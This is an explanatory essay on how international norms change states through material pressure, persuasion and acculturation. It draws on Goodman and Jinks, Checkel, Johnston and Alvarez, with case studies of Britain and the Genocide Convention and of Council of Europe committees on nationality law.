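# Persuasion, acculturation and coercion as ways in which international norms change states and firms

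## What it means for an international norm to change a state

International norms are shared standards of how states ought to behave. Some appear in treaties, such as the prohibition of genocide, while others rest on common expectation alone. Scholars of international law and international relations use the term state socialization for the process by which a state comes to follow the norms of the states around it. Since about 2000, much of their work has been about how this happens. A government may change course because other states reward or punish it, because its officials come to think the norm is right, or because it wants to resemble the states it sees as peers or have their approval. Firms face similar influences when they sign industry codes or, more recently, AI safety commitments that no court enforces.

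States often follow international law and norms, sometimes giving up a great deal to do so, even though no world government enforces them the way police and courts enforce the law inside a country. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes an international system whose law and norms operate "without direct punitive capacity". *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions* (Drezner, 2003) gives examples of compliance from the 1990s. European governments cut spending and tightened monetary policy to meet the Maastricht Treaty's conditions for a common currency, although unemployment had reached double digits. In Paraguay, the officers behind a moderately popular coup backed down when they faced exclusion from Mercosur, the regional free-trade association.

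In both of those cases, a government could gain or lose money or trade. Human rights law is harder to explain, because a government that tortures its own prisoners usually does its neighbours little harm, and they have little reason to put resources into stopping it. In *Socializing States*, the legal scholars Goodman and Jinks (2013) start from this difficulty and point out that, without central enforcement, it is not obvious how such law matters at all.

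### Norms, compliance and internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norms differ from other rules in a quality they call "oughtness". People who break a norm expect disapproval, so they explain themselves. Researchers can therefore detect a norm without checking whether anyone obeys it. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against mines, since otherwise there would have been nothing to justify. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Racial superiority and imperial rule were norms too, in the sense that powerful groups thought them proper.

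A regime is the set of norms, rules and procedures that governs one area of international relations, such as arms control or human rights, often with a treaty at its centre. Compliance is conduct that matches the rules, whatever the reason for it. A country with no whaling fleet complies with a whaling ban without doing anything, so compliance alone is weak evidence that a norm has changed anything.

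Socialization is a stronger claim. Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, uses a 1969 definition of socialization as the process of inducting actors into the norms and rules of a community, with internalization as its endpoint. To internalize a norm is to accept it as valid and follow it without outside pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that, at the extreme, people take a norm so much for granted that conforming to it provokes no reaction. A later definition, in Checkel's *Socialization and violence* (2017), mentions only the adoption of a community's norms and rules, not the endpoint. Under the older definition, a government that obeys only under threat of sanction has complied but has not been socialized, whereas under the newer one this is open to argument.

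Alvarez (2005), replying to Goodman and Jinks, objected that only people socialize, not states. Goodman and Jinks (2005), in *International Law and State Socialization*, agreed that what a state does reflects the socialization of particular individuals, and that research has to find out which ones. They still defended studying states in aggregate. They argued that a historian who studied constitution-making in a hundred countries would find no two processes alike, but that someone who looked only at the individual processes would miss that national constitutions are strikingly similar and growing more so.

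Rationalists in international relations treat a government as an actor with settled preferences that chooses whatever serves them best, so a norm matters mainly when keeping or breaking it changes what the government gains or loses. Constructivists hold that those preferences, and a government's idea of what kind of state it governs, come partly from its dealings with others. Checkel, in *Why Comply?* (2001), puts coercion and material incentives on the rationalist side and social learning on the constructivist side, and argues that each school explains part of compliance. Finnemore and Sikkink go further and find the opposition between the schools unhelpful, because people who promote norms often plan deliberately how to change what others want, an activity they call "strategic social construction".

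### The three mechanisms of Goodman and Jinks

Goodman and Jinks (2004), in *How to Influence States*, cut across this quarrel by asking what, concretely, moves the target. They distinguished three mechanisms.

Coercion here works through material rewards for conforming and punishments for refusing. Persuasion occurs when actors weigh the content of a norm and change their minds about it. Acculturation occurs when a state takes on the beliefs and habits of the states around it without weighing the norm's merits. The pressure comes from a reference group, the set of actors whose opinion or example the state cares about. It can be social, such as praise and shaming, or cognitive, as when officials identify with a group and feel uncomfortable about differing from it.

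They thought lawyers had overlooked acculturation. Coercion and persuasion, they wrote, "inexplicably predominate in international legal studies", even though structural obstacles keep regimes built on either one from working well in human rights law. Their 2005 reply traced the neglect to the often unexamined assumption that an effective legal regime must either coerce or persuade. Models of coercion leave out the complexity of the social world in which states act, and models of persuasion leave out many of the ways norms spread. After adding acculturation to the list, they drew on all three mechanisms for advice on treaty design, covering membership, the precision of obligations and enforcement.

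The complaint was fair, at least about some of the writing of the time. Drezner sorted the influence of international institutions on domestic politics into contracting, coercion and persuasion, and left out conformity. He knew the argument that governments copy accepted global practices without understanding the logic behind them, but objected that it made the spread of norms too passive. Checkel recounts that one group of sociologists, however, had long studied how global models lead many states to adopt similar policies and bureaucracies. Goodman and Jinks brought this idea of conformity from sociology into international law.

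Goodman and Jinks take an example from Brian Simpson's history of Britain and the Genocide Convention. The British government at first thought a treaty unnecessary, since genocide was already a crime under international law, but it gave way as its isolation became embarrassing. In December 1948 the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary by telegram that failing to vote for the text would put Britain in "a minority consisting of the Slav States and South Africa". Britain voted in favour. The telegram concerned which states Britain would be grouped with and the criticism it would attract. Goodman and Jinks note that officials moved by such concerns were not assessing the merits of the ban on genocide.

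Britain accepted the prohibition of genocide throughout, so it did not learn a new norm when embarrassment led it to support a treaty. Embarrassment was not enough to secure ratification, which stalled. In a 1955 minute, a Foreign Office official was still complaining of "solid obstruction" by the Home Office.

In the 2004 scheme, "coercion" includes rewards as well as penalties. An aid package and an embargo both count because both alter the target's costs and benefits, and neither requires its government to think any better of the norm. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since nobody would normally say that a scholarship coerces a student. In their 2013 book, Goodman and Jinks call the mechanism "material inducement", probably because that name is more accurate. It fits a loan as well as an embargo, and the word "material" distinguishes the mechanism from acculturation,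 in which the rewards and penalties are praise and blame. A plainer term for the same mechanism is material pressure.

Treating rewards and penalties as one category, whatever it is called, hides differences between them. *Status as a Reward*, a later comment on work by Anne van Aaken and Betül Simsek, endorses the view that rewards are not simply the reverse of penalties. It also distinguishes between kinds of reward that are easy to confuse, such as the gains from cooperation that come with joining a treaty and the financial or technical help a state may receive to carry it out.

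### One practice, ended for three different reasons

Suppose a state still executes people for crimes they committed as children, and suppose it stops.

A state might stop executing people under material pressure. Its largest trading partner announces that it will withdraw tariff preferences within a year unless the law changes. The finance ministry works out the loss, and the cabinet decides that the executions are not worth it. Ministers' views on punishment have not changed. If the partner loses interest, or the country finds another buyer for its exports, the state no longer has that reason for the reform.

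It might stop because of persuasion. Judges and prosecutors attend a series of meetings with foreign colleagues, hear evidence that adolescents weigh consequences less well than adults do, argue about it, and come home believing the practice is unjust. They then convince the justice minister. Because no threat was involved, lifting a threat would change nothing, but a better argument for the practice might change their minds.

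Or it might stop through acculturation. Every other state in the region has ended the practice, and at each annual meeting the ambassador hears the country listed beside two governments that the cabinet despises, so ministers want it off the list. Less publicly, a committee rewriting the criminal code might copy a respected neighbour's code, including its age limit, because the committee thinks a modern code should look like that. Nobody in either case examines whether the practice is wrong. The reform is as secure as the state's attachment to that group of peers, and it would weaken if the neighbours went back to executions or if a new government looked elsewhere for its models.

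The written law is the same in all three stories, and a real government would probably feel all three influences at once, so scholars disagree about how far anyone can separate them.

| | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target weighs | Costs and benefits | The merits of the norm | Its relationships with a reference group |
| Whether its preferences change | No; only the price of acting on them | Yes | Not necessarily |
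| Whether it privately accepts the norm | Not required | Yes | Not required; acceptance may be partial or come later |

The categories in the table's last column are not always distinct. An acculturated official may repeat the right phrases for years and half believe them, which is neither the finance ministry's calculation nor the judges' conviction. The mechanism also doesn't determine where a state ends up. *Pathways to Socialisation* follows China into United Nations peacekeeping and Russia into multilateral development aid, and argues that rivalry with Western powers drove both, as each wanted a competitive edge and higher international status. Each went from rejecting the norms to passively accepting them, and then to actively learning and internalizing them, without feeling that it belonged to the group that held them. If that reading is right, a concern for standing can lead a government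 to real acceptance, and the table describes how a change starts better than how it ends.

### Where Johnston and Checkel draw the lines

Johnston used different categories. *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (Johnston 2001) concentrated on persuasion and social influence. Under social influence, a state conforms to win social rewards, such as status and praise, or to escape social punishments, such as shaming. *Social States* (Johnston 2008), a later book on China's part in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, added a third process, mimicking, in which a newcomer copies what the others do because copying is the quickest way to get by in an unfamiliar setting.

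Johnston's concept of persuasion is close to Goodman and Jinks's. Their concept of acculturation, though, covers both mimicking and social influence, which Johnston treats as separate processes. There is a good case for separating them, because a delegation can copy its neighbours' paperwork without an audience, while one that signs a treaty to avoid blame needs an audience whose opinion it cares about. Johnston leaves material rewards and penalties out of his three processes because his book is about why states cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power.

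Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, proposed strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion, which differ in how an official reasons. Under strategic calculation, the official works out what conforming will bring. Under role playing, the official learns what the group expects of someone in that position and does it, whether or not he or she agrees. Normative suasion changes what the official wants. Checkel (2004) had already linked it to "deep cooperation", meaning a shift in preferences or identity.

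Checkel describes a first type of socialization, in which actors settle into playing a role, and a second, deeper type, in which they accept that the norm is right. It is less clear whether calculation also counts as socialization. If it does, Checkel asks in the 2013 paper where rational choice stops and social construction begins. Goodman and Jinks avoid some of this problem by classifying the pressure as material or social, but they then have to put a diplomat who calculates the reputational damage in the same category as one who conforms out of habit.

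Shawcross's telegram counts as a different mechanism in each account. For Goodman and Jinks it is evidence of acculturation. In Johnston's terms it is social influence, because the influence came from fear of criticism before an audience. A reader of Checkel could reasonably call it strategic calculation, since Shawcross was telling the foreign secretary the consequences of a wrong vote.

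## How to tell which mechanism is at work

A state might stop executing juvenile offenders because its ministers feared a tariff, were persuaded that the practice was wrong, or disliked being grouped with other states that did it. The resulting law is the same in each case. Goodman and Jinks point out that all three mechanisms change behaviour, so researchers have to infer which one operated from other evidence. Social scientists call this an identification problem. Mistakes can be expensive, because a donor that wrongly thinks a government believes in a reform it was paid to adopt may end the payments, and the government may then drop the reform.

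Four kinds of observation help. The table sets out what one would expect to see if a single mechanism were at work.

| What to observe | Material pressure | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward or threat ends | Compliance lapses | Compliance continues | Compliance continues |
| Nobody is watching | Compliance lapses | Compliance continues | It lapses if the motive was approval, and continues if it was habit or identification |
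| The reference group changes | No effect | No effect without new arguments | Compliance weakens |
| Who adopts the norm first | States that depend most on whoever offers the reward or makes the threat | States where the problem is worst and officials have met the arguments | States whose peers have adopted it, whatever the local need |

Withdrawing a reward is a good test for material pressure. Checkel, in *Persuasion in International Institutions*, argues that an official who complies out of self-interest will calculate differently once the incentives change, while internalized compliance is more robust. But Goodman and Jinks expect acculturation to last too, so a practice that continues after a subsidy ends could come from conviction or from conformity. It could also survive because repealing a law takes effort.

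Goodman and Jinks identify acculturation mainly by incomplete internalization, in which a government professes a norm in public but ignores it in daily practice. They call this acculturation's "footprint", since a persuaded government would have no reason to profess one thing and do another. The gap is evidence against persuasion but not against material pressure, because a government that signed a treaty to get aid also has a motive to cheat where no one looks. The gap can also appear when a government has been persuaded but can't enforce the norm. Stubbins Bates (2014), in *Sophisticated Constructivism in Human Rights Compliance Theory*, describes research by Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse on "areas of limited statehood", where a central government does not control its local officials, or where warlords and criminal groups operate. A government in that position might sincerely accept the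 ban on torture but be unable to stop torture from happening.

Patterns of adoption have a similar weakness. If states copy an institution they have little use for, local need did not drive them. But neighbours often share a donor and a main trading partner and attend the same conferences, so a regional cluster of adoptions could result from persuasion, acculturation or coercion unless researchers account for those links.

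### Britain and the Genocide Convention, 1948 to 1970

Brian Simpson's history of Britain and the Genocide Convention, the source of Shawcross's telegram, uses government files to trace the treaty over more than twenty years. Alvarez (2005), in *Do States Socialize?*, retells it at length as a check on Goodman and Jinks's theory. Britain had just helped defeat a genocidal regime and did not want to keep genocide as an option. But it nearly voted against the treaty and did not ratify it until 1970.

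The Labour government doubted that a treaty was needed. It also feared that a treaty few states joined might weaken the existing condemnation of genocide, as the Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, explained in February 1948. Government lawyers worried that the draft would cover attacks on a people's culture and might retroactively criminalise things Britain had done in its colonies. No other state was so dismissive. By June a Home Office minute called the British position "dangerously near unsupportable", and in July officials feared Britain would be accused of being the only state that would do nothing to discourage genocide. Shawcross sent his telegram in December, and Britain voted for the text.

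Ratification then stalled over extradition. The convention barred its members from refusing extradition requests, and officials foresaw requests from governments pursuing a political vendetta. The Home Office was willing to join with a reservation, a formal statement that would have exempted Britain from part of the treaty to protect political asylum. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, rejected this. As late as 1960 a Foreign Office minute described reservations on essential articles as "both morally wrong and legally invalid". In Simpson's view, the two departments would have avoided their long argument if the Foreign Office had conceded this point. Australia, Canada and Sri Lanka had joined by 1952, but the United States had not, which gave officials a reason to wait.

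A Jewish member of Parliament kept pressing the government to ratify the Genocide Convention. Inside the Foreign Office, supporters of ratification argued that Britain looked insensitive to the Holocaust, invited charges of antisemitism and was, with apartheid South Africa, among the last states not to have ratified. Philip Allott, then a young lawyer, helped persuade the government not to file reservations, and a new Labour government reversed the policy. When Simpson wrote, three decades after ratification, Britain had received only one extradition request under the treaty, for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, and the genocide charges in that case had failed.

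### Alvarez's reading and the 2005 reply

Alvarez shows that this story offers some support for each school. Believers in persuasion can point to the Jewish organizations that lobbied for the treaty. Realists, who think power moves states, can take the long delay and the single extradition request as signs that the treaty hardly mattered. The talk of prestige and pariahs supports acculturation. But Alvarez thinks that explaining Britain's hesitation also requires factors the theory leaves out. The Home Office answered to Parliament, the Foreign Office cared about its extradition treaties and Britain's standing abroad, and willing officials could use paperwork to delay for years. Individual stamina and lawyers' objections also mattered.

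Alvarez also doubted the theory's account of how officials think. The British files are full of specific costs and benefits, even for a largely symbolic treaty. Most of the officials would have said they were advancing Britain's interests, and none would have called it mimicry. Alvarez asked why officials would conform without noticing, and why they would continue once scholars had pointed it out.

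Harold Koh, an international lawyer who replied alongside Alvarez, raised different omissions. According to Goodman and Jinks, he argued that a state's social position affects how it responds to pressure, citing the United States, China and North Korea as examples, and that states that have recently gone through a political transition also respond differently.

Goodman and Jinks read the same files as a record of status pressure. They cite Simpson's remark that embarrassment was "always a powerful motive in British diplomacy", and the Home Office's suspicion that diplomats would put prestige ahead of its concerns. Their best evidence is probably that Britain gave way in the 1948 vote, when a consensus of states backed the text, but stalled on ratification, which other states took up unevenly. Pressure to conform should weaken when the group is divided, and it seems to have done so here. But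 bureaucratic obstruction would have produced the same delay, because voting for the text took one decision, while ratifying it meant drafting detailed legislation and winning over the Home Office.

They also attribute Fitzmaurice's refusal of a reservation to global values, in this case those of treaty law. That may be a fair description of Fitzmaurice, but if both support for the treaty and resistance to it count as effects of global culture, it is hard to see what evidence in the files could have counted against the theory.

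Goodman and Jinks conceded that the missing variables of bureaucracy, leadership and legal doctrine matter, and added national wealth, regime type and recent civil war to the list. But they denied that this weakened their argument. These variables, they argued, make a mechanism stronger or weaker but do not identify the mechanism. A correlation between wealth and compliance, for instance, would still need explaining. They welcomed more case studies, provided that each considered all three mechanisms, but thought Britain a risky case to generalize from because it was powerful, democratic, committed to the rule of law and already opposed to genocide.

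This argument is logically sound, but in the British case the departments did more than dampen outside pressure. They held it off for some twenty years, and that delay is most of what needs explaining. Later evidence also favours Alvarez on this point. In a 2014 book reviewed by Stubbins Bates, Courtney Hillebrecht coded 585 judgments of the European and Inter-American human rights courts by whether governments had carried them out. Governments were more likely to comply the more their domestic institutions constrained the executive. Britain had complied with 71 per cent of the European court's judgments against it, even as its politicians and newspapers attacked the court.

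### When disapproval has a price

A government may fear criticism in itself, or because it expects the critics to withhold loans, votes or military help later. Rationalist lawyers explain much compliance in the second way, arguing that a state known for breaking its word will get worse terms in its next agreement or be shut out. Stubbins Bates notes that acculturation may overlap with this reputational school, whose main author is Andrew Guzman. Goodman and Jinks's definitions class fear of the criticism itself as acculturation and fear of losing a loan as material pressure, but a minister may not know which fear is driving the decision. Goodman and Jinks accept that officials experience social pressure as a penalty. They add that nobody calculates it precisely, and that under some conditions people "hoard" legitimacy, which someone who valued approval only for its material benefits would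 have less reason to do.

It isn't clear from the British files which mechanism was at work. In July 1952 the Home Office and the Foreign Office jointly warned the cabinet that staying out gave "useful propaganda to the Communists", and such propaganda could lose a country allies in the Cold War. Shawcross's telegram seems more concerned with standing, because he objected to the states Britain would be grouped with. Yet he also wanted to use the Slav states' isolation to argue that their system was backward, which was part of the same Cold War contest. He also expected severe criticism that he himself considered "justified", which suggests that he had formed some opinion on the merits and did not care only about appearances.

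Comparing a government's reactions to different critics would be a better test than parsing telegrams. If it reacts to reproach from states that can do nothing to it, or minds a close peer's opinion more than that of a larger trading partner, the material explanation is doubtful. Researchers can also check whether anyone estimated what the disapproval would cost. In the papers that Goodman and Jinks quote, no official names a loan or a contract that Britain stood to lose by staying out. This is only weak evidence against the material explanation, since officials often leave the obvious unsaid.

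Another test is to compare norms that powerful states liked with norms that they did not. Alvarez warned that a theory of conformity would feed complaints of Western neocolonialism. Goodman and Jinks answered that decolonization and women's suffrage spread in the same general pattern as norms that suited powerful states, and that these states often come late to human rights law. If so, rewards and threats from the strongest states cannot explain the whole pattern. Persuasion could still be at work, because campaigners argued hard for both decolonization and women's suffrage.

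### Checkel's interviews and minutes

Koh had described acculturation as a halfway stage between coercion and persuasion, in which conviction is incomplete. Goodman and Jinks replied that they meant a process, not a result. An official can come to accept a norm completely because modern states are supposed to have it, without weighing its merits. This reply keeps acculturation distinct from persuasion but makes it harder to measure. Sincere belief no longer proves persuasion, so a researcher has to find out how the official came to believe.

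Checkel tried to identify the mechanism at work in a committee of experts on nationality law at the Council of Europe, the human rights organization in Strasbourg. He interviewed its members in five rounds over five years and read confidential summaries of nearly all its meetings. He asked members about their own thinking and whether it had changed. He also asked them to rank four descriptions of their dealings with one another (coercion, bargaining, persuasion and imitation), and to say whether the ranking had shifted over time and why. He then compared the interviews with the minutes and with secondary sources. He concluded that at least two people appeared to have rethought their views.

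Checkel made further checks in the case of Petro Chaliy, a legal scholar who ran the citizenship department of Ukraine's presidential administration in the mid-1990s. He interviewed Chaliy, Chaliy's collaborators and his Western contacts, and compared what Chaliy had written about citizenship before and after those contacts. He also asked whether Ukrainian policy would have been different without the Western effort to persuade, and whether the new beliefs had turned into new policy. This method is called process tracing, in which political scientists reconstruct a decision step by step and test the steps against rival explanations.

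Checkel admits that none of this directly shows what people think. The evidence depends heavily on what they say, and he suggests adding content analysis and interview techniques from clinical psychology. He also admits that he had too many possible causes for the number of cases to tell which of them mattered, a problem called overdetermination. He gives little attention to power in the wider world, and asks whether persuasion ever leads to an outcome that the materially powerful states do not want. A clear example would be strong evidence for persuasion, because pressure from those states could not explain it.

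Checkel's list of four descriptions also leaves out the person who simply did not want to be the odd one out, so Shawcross would have had to choose between bargaining and imitation. And an interview will miss any conformity that the official has not noticed, which was Alvarez's worry about the British. Even so, Checkel has good reason to reject the alternative of studying only what people say in debate, because a delegate who has changed her mind can make the same speech as one who is using an argument as a tactic.

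By 2013 acculturation still lacked a comparable body of interview evidence. Stubbins Bates criticizes Goodman and Jinks's book of that year for using findings from individual and social psychology to explain how states behave. Goodman and Jinks had anticipated this objection but did not engage with existing compliance research that looks within the state at the officials who act for it. Stubbins Bates recommends interviewing those officials, individually and in groups, about the pressures they feel to conform.

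Hillebrecht cautions against "dummy socialization", the assumption that a state has been socialized because it belongs to an institution. She also cautions that "smoking gun" evidence can support a hypothesis when found but cannot refute one when absent. Shawcross's telegram is evidence of this kind. If he had made the same point by telephone, the status pressure would have been just as real, but the file would contain no record of it.

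Goodman and Jinks ended their 2013 book with a list of proposed studies. One would test whether states in a network move towards the network's average practice or towards that of a model member. Another would compare states' reasons for ratifying human rights treaties and then track their conduct. If the mechanisms differ as the theory holds, states should behave differently after ratifying depending on whether they joined to get aid, because other states had joined, or out of conviction.

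## Persuasion and the conditions it needs

Abram and Antonia Chayes, scholars with long experience of compliance diplomacy, called persuasion the "principal engine" for getting states to comply. Checkel thinks they overstated its importance. His fieldwork suggests that persuasion does occur, but often fails without several favourable conditions.

### Framing, cueing and teaching

In their 2004 article, Goodman and Jinks described two techniques of persuasion. The first, framing, links an issue to something the listener already accepts. Suppose campaigners want a government to stop executing people for crimes they committed as children. If the government has already accepted duties towards children, the campaigners might present the practice as a question of child protection rather than criminal justice. Ministers then only have to recognise that a value they already hold covers the case.

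Cueing prompts listeners to think harder about an issue they had regarded as settled. New information, such as research on how adolescents judge consequences, can do this, and so can a question they cannot answer on the spot. Cueing works only if listeners then reason about the issue, whereas framing can succeed with little reflection.

Some scholars add teaching, in which an international body with recognized expertise instructs officials in what a modern state should do. The usual example is Martha Finnemore's work on UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science. Checkel objects that her account leaves out the exchange between UNESCO's staff and the officials they teach. As he reads it, the staff teach, something happens "between the earlobes" of the national civil servants, and their values change. Teaching is also weak evidence of persuasion, because officials can adopt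 what they are taught without being convinced by it.

Checkel focuses on argumentative persuasion, in which one person tries to convince another through principled debate and the other remains free to refuse. He sets aside what he calls manipulative persuasion, which the political scientist William Riker studied. Politicians who use it win by rearranging the choices in front of others, which can change a vote without changing anyone's mind. Framing can be either kind, depending on whether the listener would still agree after noticing the frame.

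### Risse and Checkel on arguing

Thomas Risse's *Let's Argue!* (2000) brought the ideas of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas into the study of diplomacy. In bargaining, each side arrives knowing what it wants and uses threats, promises and concessions to get as much of it as possible. In arguing, participants can challenge whether a speaker's facts are true, whether the norm is right, and whether the speaker is sincere, and each is prepared to give way to a better argument. Arguing requires some shared experience to appeal to, which Habermas calls a common lifeworld. Participants must also treat one another as equals, so that rank and force do not settle the question. Real negotiations only approximate these conditions.

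Checkel is sceptical, reporting that many researchers who do fieldwork have found that minds change because the persuader is appealing and the listener is open-minded, not because of the force of the better argument. The most logical case may fail if a weak debater makes it or if the listener holds deep opposing beliefs. He also finds Habermas's theory difficult to test because it depends on people persuading one another but does not explain how they do it. He therefore turned to experiments on persuasion in social psychology, though he concedes that many scholars regard that literature as "a swamp" of conflicting results.

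A negotiator who follows Risse would try to improve the arguments and give everyone an equal hearing. One who follows Checkel would also consider who speaks, to whom, and in what setting. Checkel's account implies that a respected colleague could win people over to a bad idea. He accepts this, and compares some cases of persuasion to groupthink, in which a close-knit group talks itself into a poor decision.

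### Checkel's five conditions

From the psychological research Checkel derived five conditions. He expects persuasion to be more likely when:

- the listener faces a new or uncertain situation, because the issue is new, a crisis has struck or a policy has failed, and so has a reason to examine new information
- the listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message
- the persuader is an authoritative member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong
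- the persuader argues seriously from principle and does not lecture or make demands
- the conversation takes place in private, away from political pressure.

A rationalist could accept the first two conditions, uncertainty and inexperience, without accepting the rest of the theory, since anyone who knows little about a subject has reason to revise their beliefs when they learn new facts. Checkel replies that these two conditions only make people receptive. He adds the other three because, in his account, people change their beliefs through conversation.

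His condition about the persuader's group makes persuasion hard to distinguish from acculturation. An official who agrees with a speaker partly because she wants to belong to the speaker's group is responding to more than the merits of the argument. Evidence that a persuader had this kind of standing therefore fits both mechanisms.

Checkel (2001), in *"Going Native" in Europe?*, admits that several of the conditions are hard to falsify because researchers have no agreed measure of an insulated setting or a serious argument. His model also covers only the persuader's influence on the listener, although in a real committee the persuader's own views might shift.

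### Two committees in Strasbourg

In the early 1990s the Council of Europe set up two committees of experts, one on national minorities and the other on nationality law. They are useful to compare because they belonged to the same organization and worked in roughly the same years.

According to Checkel, the members of the minorities committee bargained from fixed positions throughout its five years and seldom tried to persuade anyone. The war in Bosnia had turned minority rights into an emotional public issue, and positions hardened early.

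Nationality law was dull by comparison, and the public paid little attention. Checkel describes a committee of 25 to 35 people that met 17 times between 1992 and 1997, usually for two or three days. It had to revise a 1963 treaty meant to prevent dual nationality. The number of dual nationals was rising rapidly despite the treaty, so the members could see that the policy had failed, but they were unsure what should replace it. The most serious debate took place in a working party of no more than ten people.

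Three of Checkel's interviewees each named, without prompting, the Swiss, Italian and Austrian representatives as the members of the working party who had changed people's minds by argument. Checkel detected that at least two members had changed their minds about whether nationality had to tie a person to a single state. Another member attended some 34 days of meetings over nearly four years and still believed, as at the start, that Europe had no right to redefine nationality. The institutions of that member's country were based on the same belief.

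The committee also included newcomers from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, many of whom knew little about the subject. Other members arranged informal discussions to teach them to think about nationality in European terms. The newcomers mostly listened, and Checkel classes their behavior as copying. He had not yet interviewed any of them, so he had the least evidence about the people who best met his condition of having few prior beliefs.

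The committee turned to bargaining in late 1995 and 1996, when it had to agree on a final text. One representative boycotted several meetings over dual nationality and hinted that their country might withhold money from the Council. The resulting convention was a compromise that made dual nationality acceptable in Europe but did not oblige any state to accept it.

Two people changed their minds, which is a modest result. Many of the experts already held liberal views on nationality before the committee first met, and several of the most European-minded of them were in the working party. The comparison between the committees is also weakened because the minorities committee differed in subject as well as publicity. Even in private, people might not have been able to discuss minority rights calmly during a war over them.

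### Ukraine and Germany

Checkel also studied the new norms in Ukraine and Germany, interviewing 85 people who had taken part in the policy debates. He chose these countries because they differed in how settled their ideas of citizenship were and how exposed their officials were to public pressure.

Ukraine had just become independent and had to decide who its citizens were. Moscow had made the major decisions in the Soviet period, so the new government had few experienced officials of its own. Petro Chaliy had come to his citizenship post from research on constitutional law and local self-government. His German counterpart was an interior ministry official who had handled citizenship for many years.

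In June 1993 Ukraine created a commission, under Deputy Foreign Minister Boris Tarasyuk, to prepare for joining the Council of Europe. It met out of public view over two years, and Tarasyuk used it to gather advice at home and abroad. Council of Europe staff discussed the issues with the Ukrainians rather than lecturing them. When Checkel asked participants to describe these dealings, most called them persuasion rather than bargaining. Ukraine adopted a civic definition of citizenship, which does not depend on ethnic descent, and one of the more liberal minority laws in the former Soviet Union.

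Ukraine might instead have adopted these norms to win Western support against Russia. Checkel answers that much of the learning took place in 1993 and early 1994, when Ukraine was still debating neutrality. It decided to seek closer ties with the West only after Leonid Kuchma's election as president in July 1994. The timing supports his argument but does not prove it. Tarasyuk's commission existed to get Ukraine into the Council of Europe, so its members had a reason to find the Council's views convincing.

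Minorities also made up more than a quarter of the population, which gave any Ukrainian government a practical reason to treat them well. Checkel accepts that self-interest explains why Ukraine considered new policies at all. But he points out that Croatia, Hungary and Latvia treated their minorities quite differently, and he credits the European norms with much of the content of Ukraine's laws.

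Germany's citizenship law dated from 1913 and based nationality on descent, a principle the postwar constitution kept. European norms entered the debate mainly through people who already wanted reform. Church activists told Checkel that they used the norms to pressure politicians. In 1992 campaigners in Berlin collected over a million signatures for dual citizenship, and in their information sheet they called Germany "an international exception". The leader of a Turkish immigrant organization was delighted to have "additional ammunition" when Checkel showed him a draft of the Council of Europe's treaty.

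There is little sign that the arguments convinced older politicians. Chancellor Helmut Kohl was still warning against dual citizenship in the autumn of 1997, though some younger Christian Democrats said that discussions with immigrant groups had made them reconsider. The law changed in 1999, but only after an election had replaced Kohl's government. Checkel attributes the reform mostly to a new generation of leaders and to domestic interest groups, and he thinks Germany might have liberalized without any European norm.

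A few officials controlled the policy in Ukraine, so persuasion could work quickly, but hardly anyone could make them carry the policy out. By the late 1990s the Council of Europe saw Ukraine as a "problem child", with disputes over the Crimean Tatars, the status of the Russian language, prison reform and the death penalty. Checkel thinks the officials had neglected the bureaucratic work of implementation, not that they had changed their minds back. Ukraine's centralized institutions gave them little incentive to do this work.

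That may be right, but Goodman and Jinks treat a gap between professed norms and practice as the mark of acculturation. The evidence that Ukrainian officials were sincere comes mainly from the interviews and Chaliy's own articles. The two countries are also too dissimilar for a comparison to establish which of the five conditions made the difference, and Checkel presents them as a first trial of his theory, not a rigorous test. Other researchers provide some support for his theory. Johnston, whose subjects included Chinese arms control officials, also found that novices are more open to persuasion.

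### Public argument and rhetorical entrapment

Checkel's preference for private settings contradicts a well-known account of how human rights norms spread. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink describe governments that at first deny accusations of abuse and later make concessions to quiet their critics, such as releasing some prisoners, signing a treaty or using the language of human rights. Campaigners then quote the leaders' words back at them, which makes it harder for leaders to reject the norm openly, a process called rhetorical entrapment. On this account, leaders who first used the language for tactical reasons may in time come to believe what they say.

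The philosopher Jon Elster wrote of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who have to justify themselves in public may behave better than their motives would lead them to. Checkel accepts that public pressure can change what politicians do but doubts that it changes what they think, because nobody has explained how tactical talk becomes real belief or shown convincingly that it does. A leader who complies only because of public pressure will reconsider when the audience loses interest.

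One possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs are inconsistent. A minister who defends a norm every week might find it easier to believe in it than to keep feeling like a hypocrite. That would be real internalization, but it would come from easing discomfort rather than weighing the norm's merits, so it would fit acculturation better than persuasion.

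The disagreement may partly be about time. Checkel limits his claim about privacy to the near term and allows that years of public debate might eventually lead politicians to act as if they had been persuaded. Publicity gets in the way at first because negotiators who bargain in the open have an incentive to take unyielding positions so that their constituents can see them fighting (David Stasavage, cited in Lewis 2005, *The Janus Face of Brussels*). Organizers of expert dialogue, whether on AI or nationality law, therefore have some reason to keep early meetings private.

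The negotiations over the International Criminal Court are a harder test, because they were large and contested, and powerful states had much at stake. In 1994 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted a statute that gave the Security Council considerable control over the court's work. The statute that states adopted in Rome in July 1998 created a more independent court, with a prosecutor who can start investigations on their own initiative if the judges agree. The vote was 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions, and the United States voted against.

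Nicole Deitelhoff (2009), in *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, argues that bargaining power cannot explain why states agreed to a strong International Criminal Court, since several of the most powerful states wanted a weaker one. She attributes the outcome to a group of like-minded governments and a coalition of non-governmental organizations that won other states over by creating "islands of persuasion", settings within a strategic negotiation where delegates could discuss the court on its merits.

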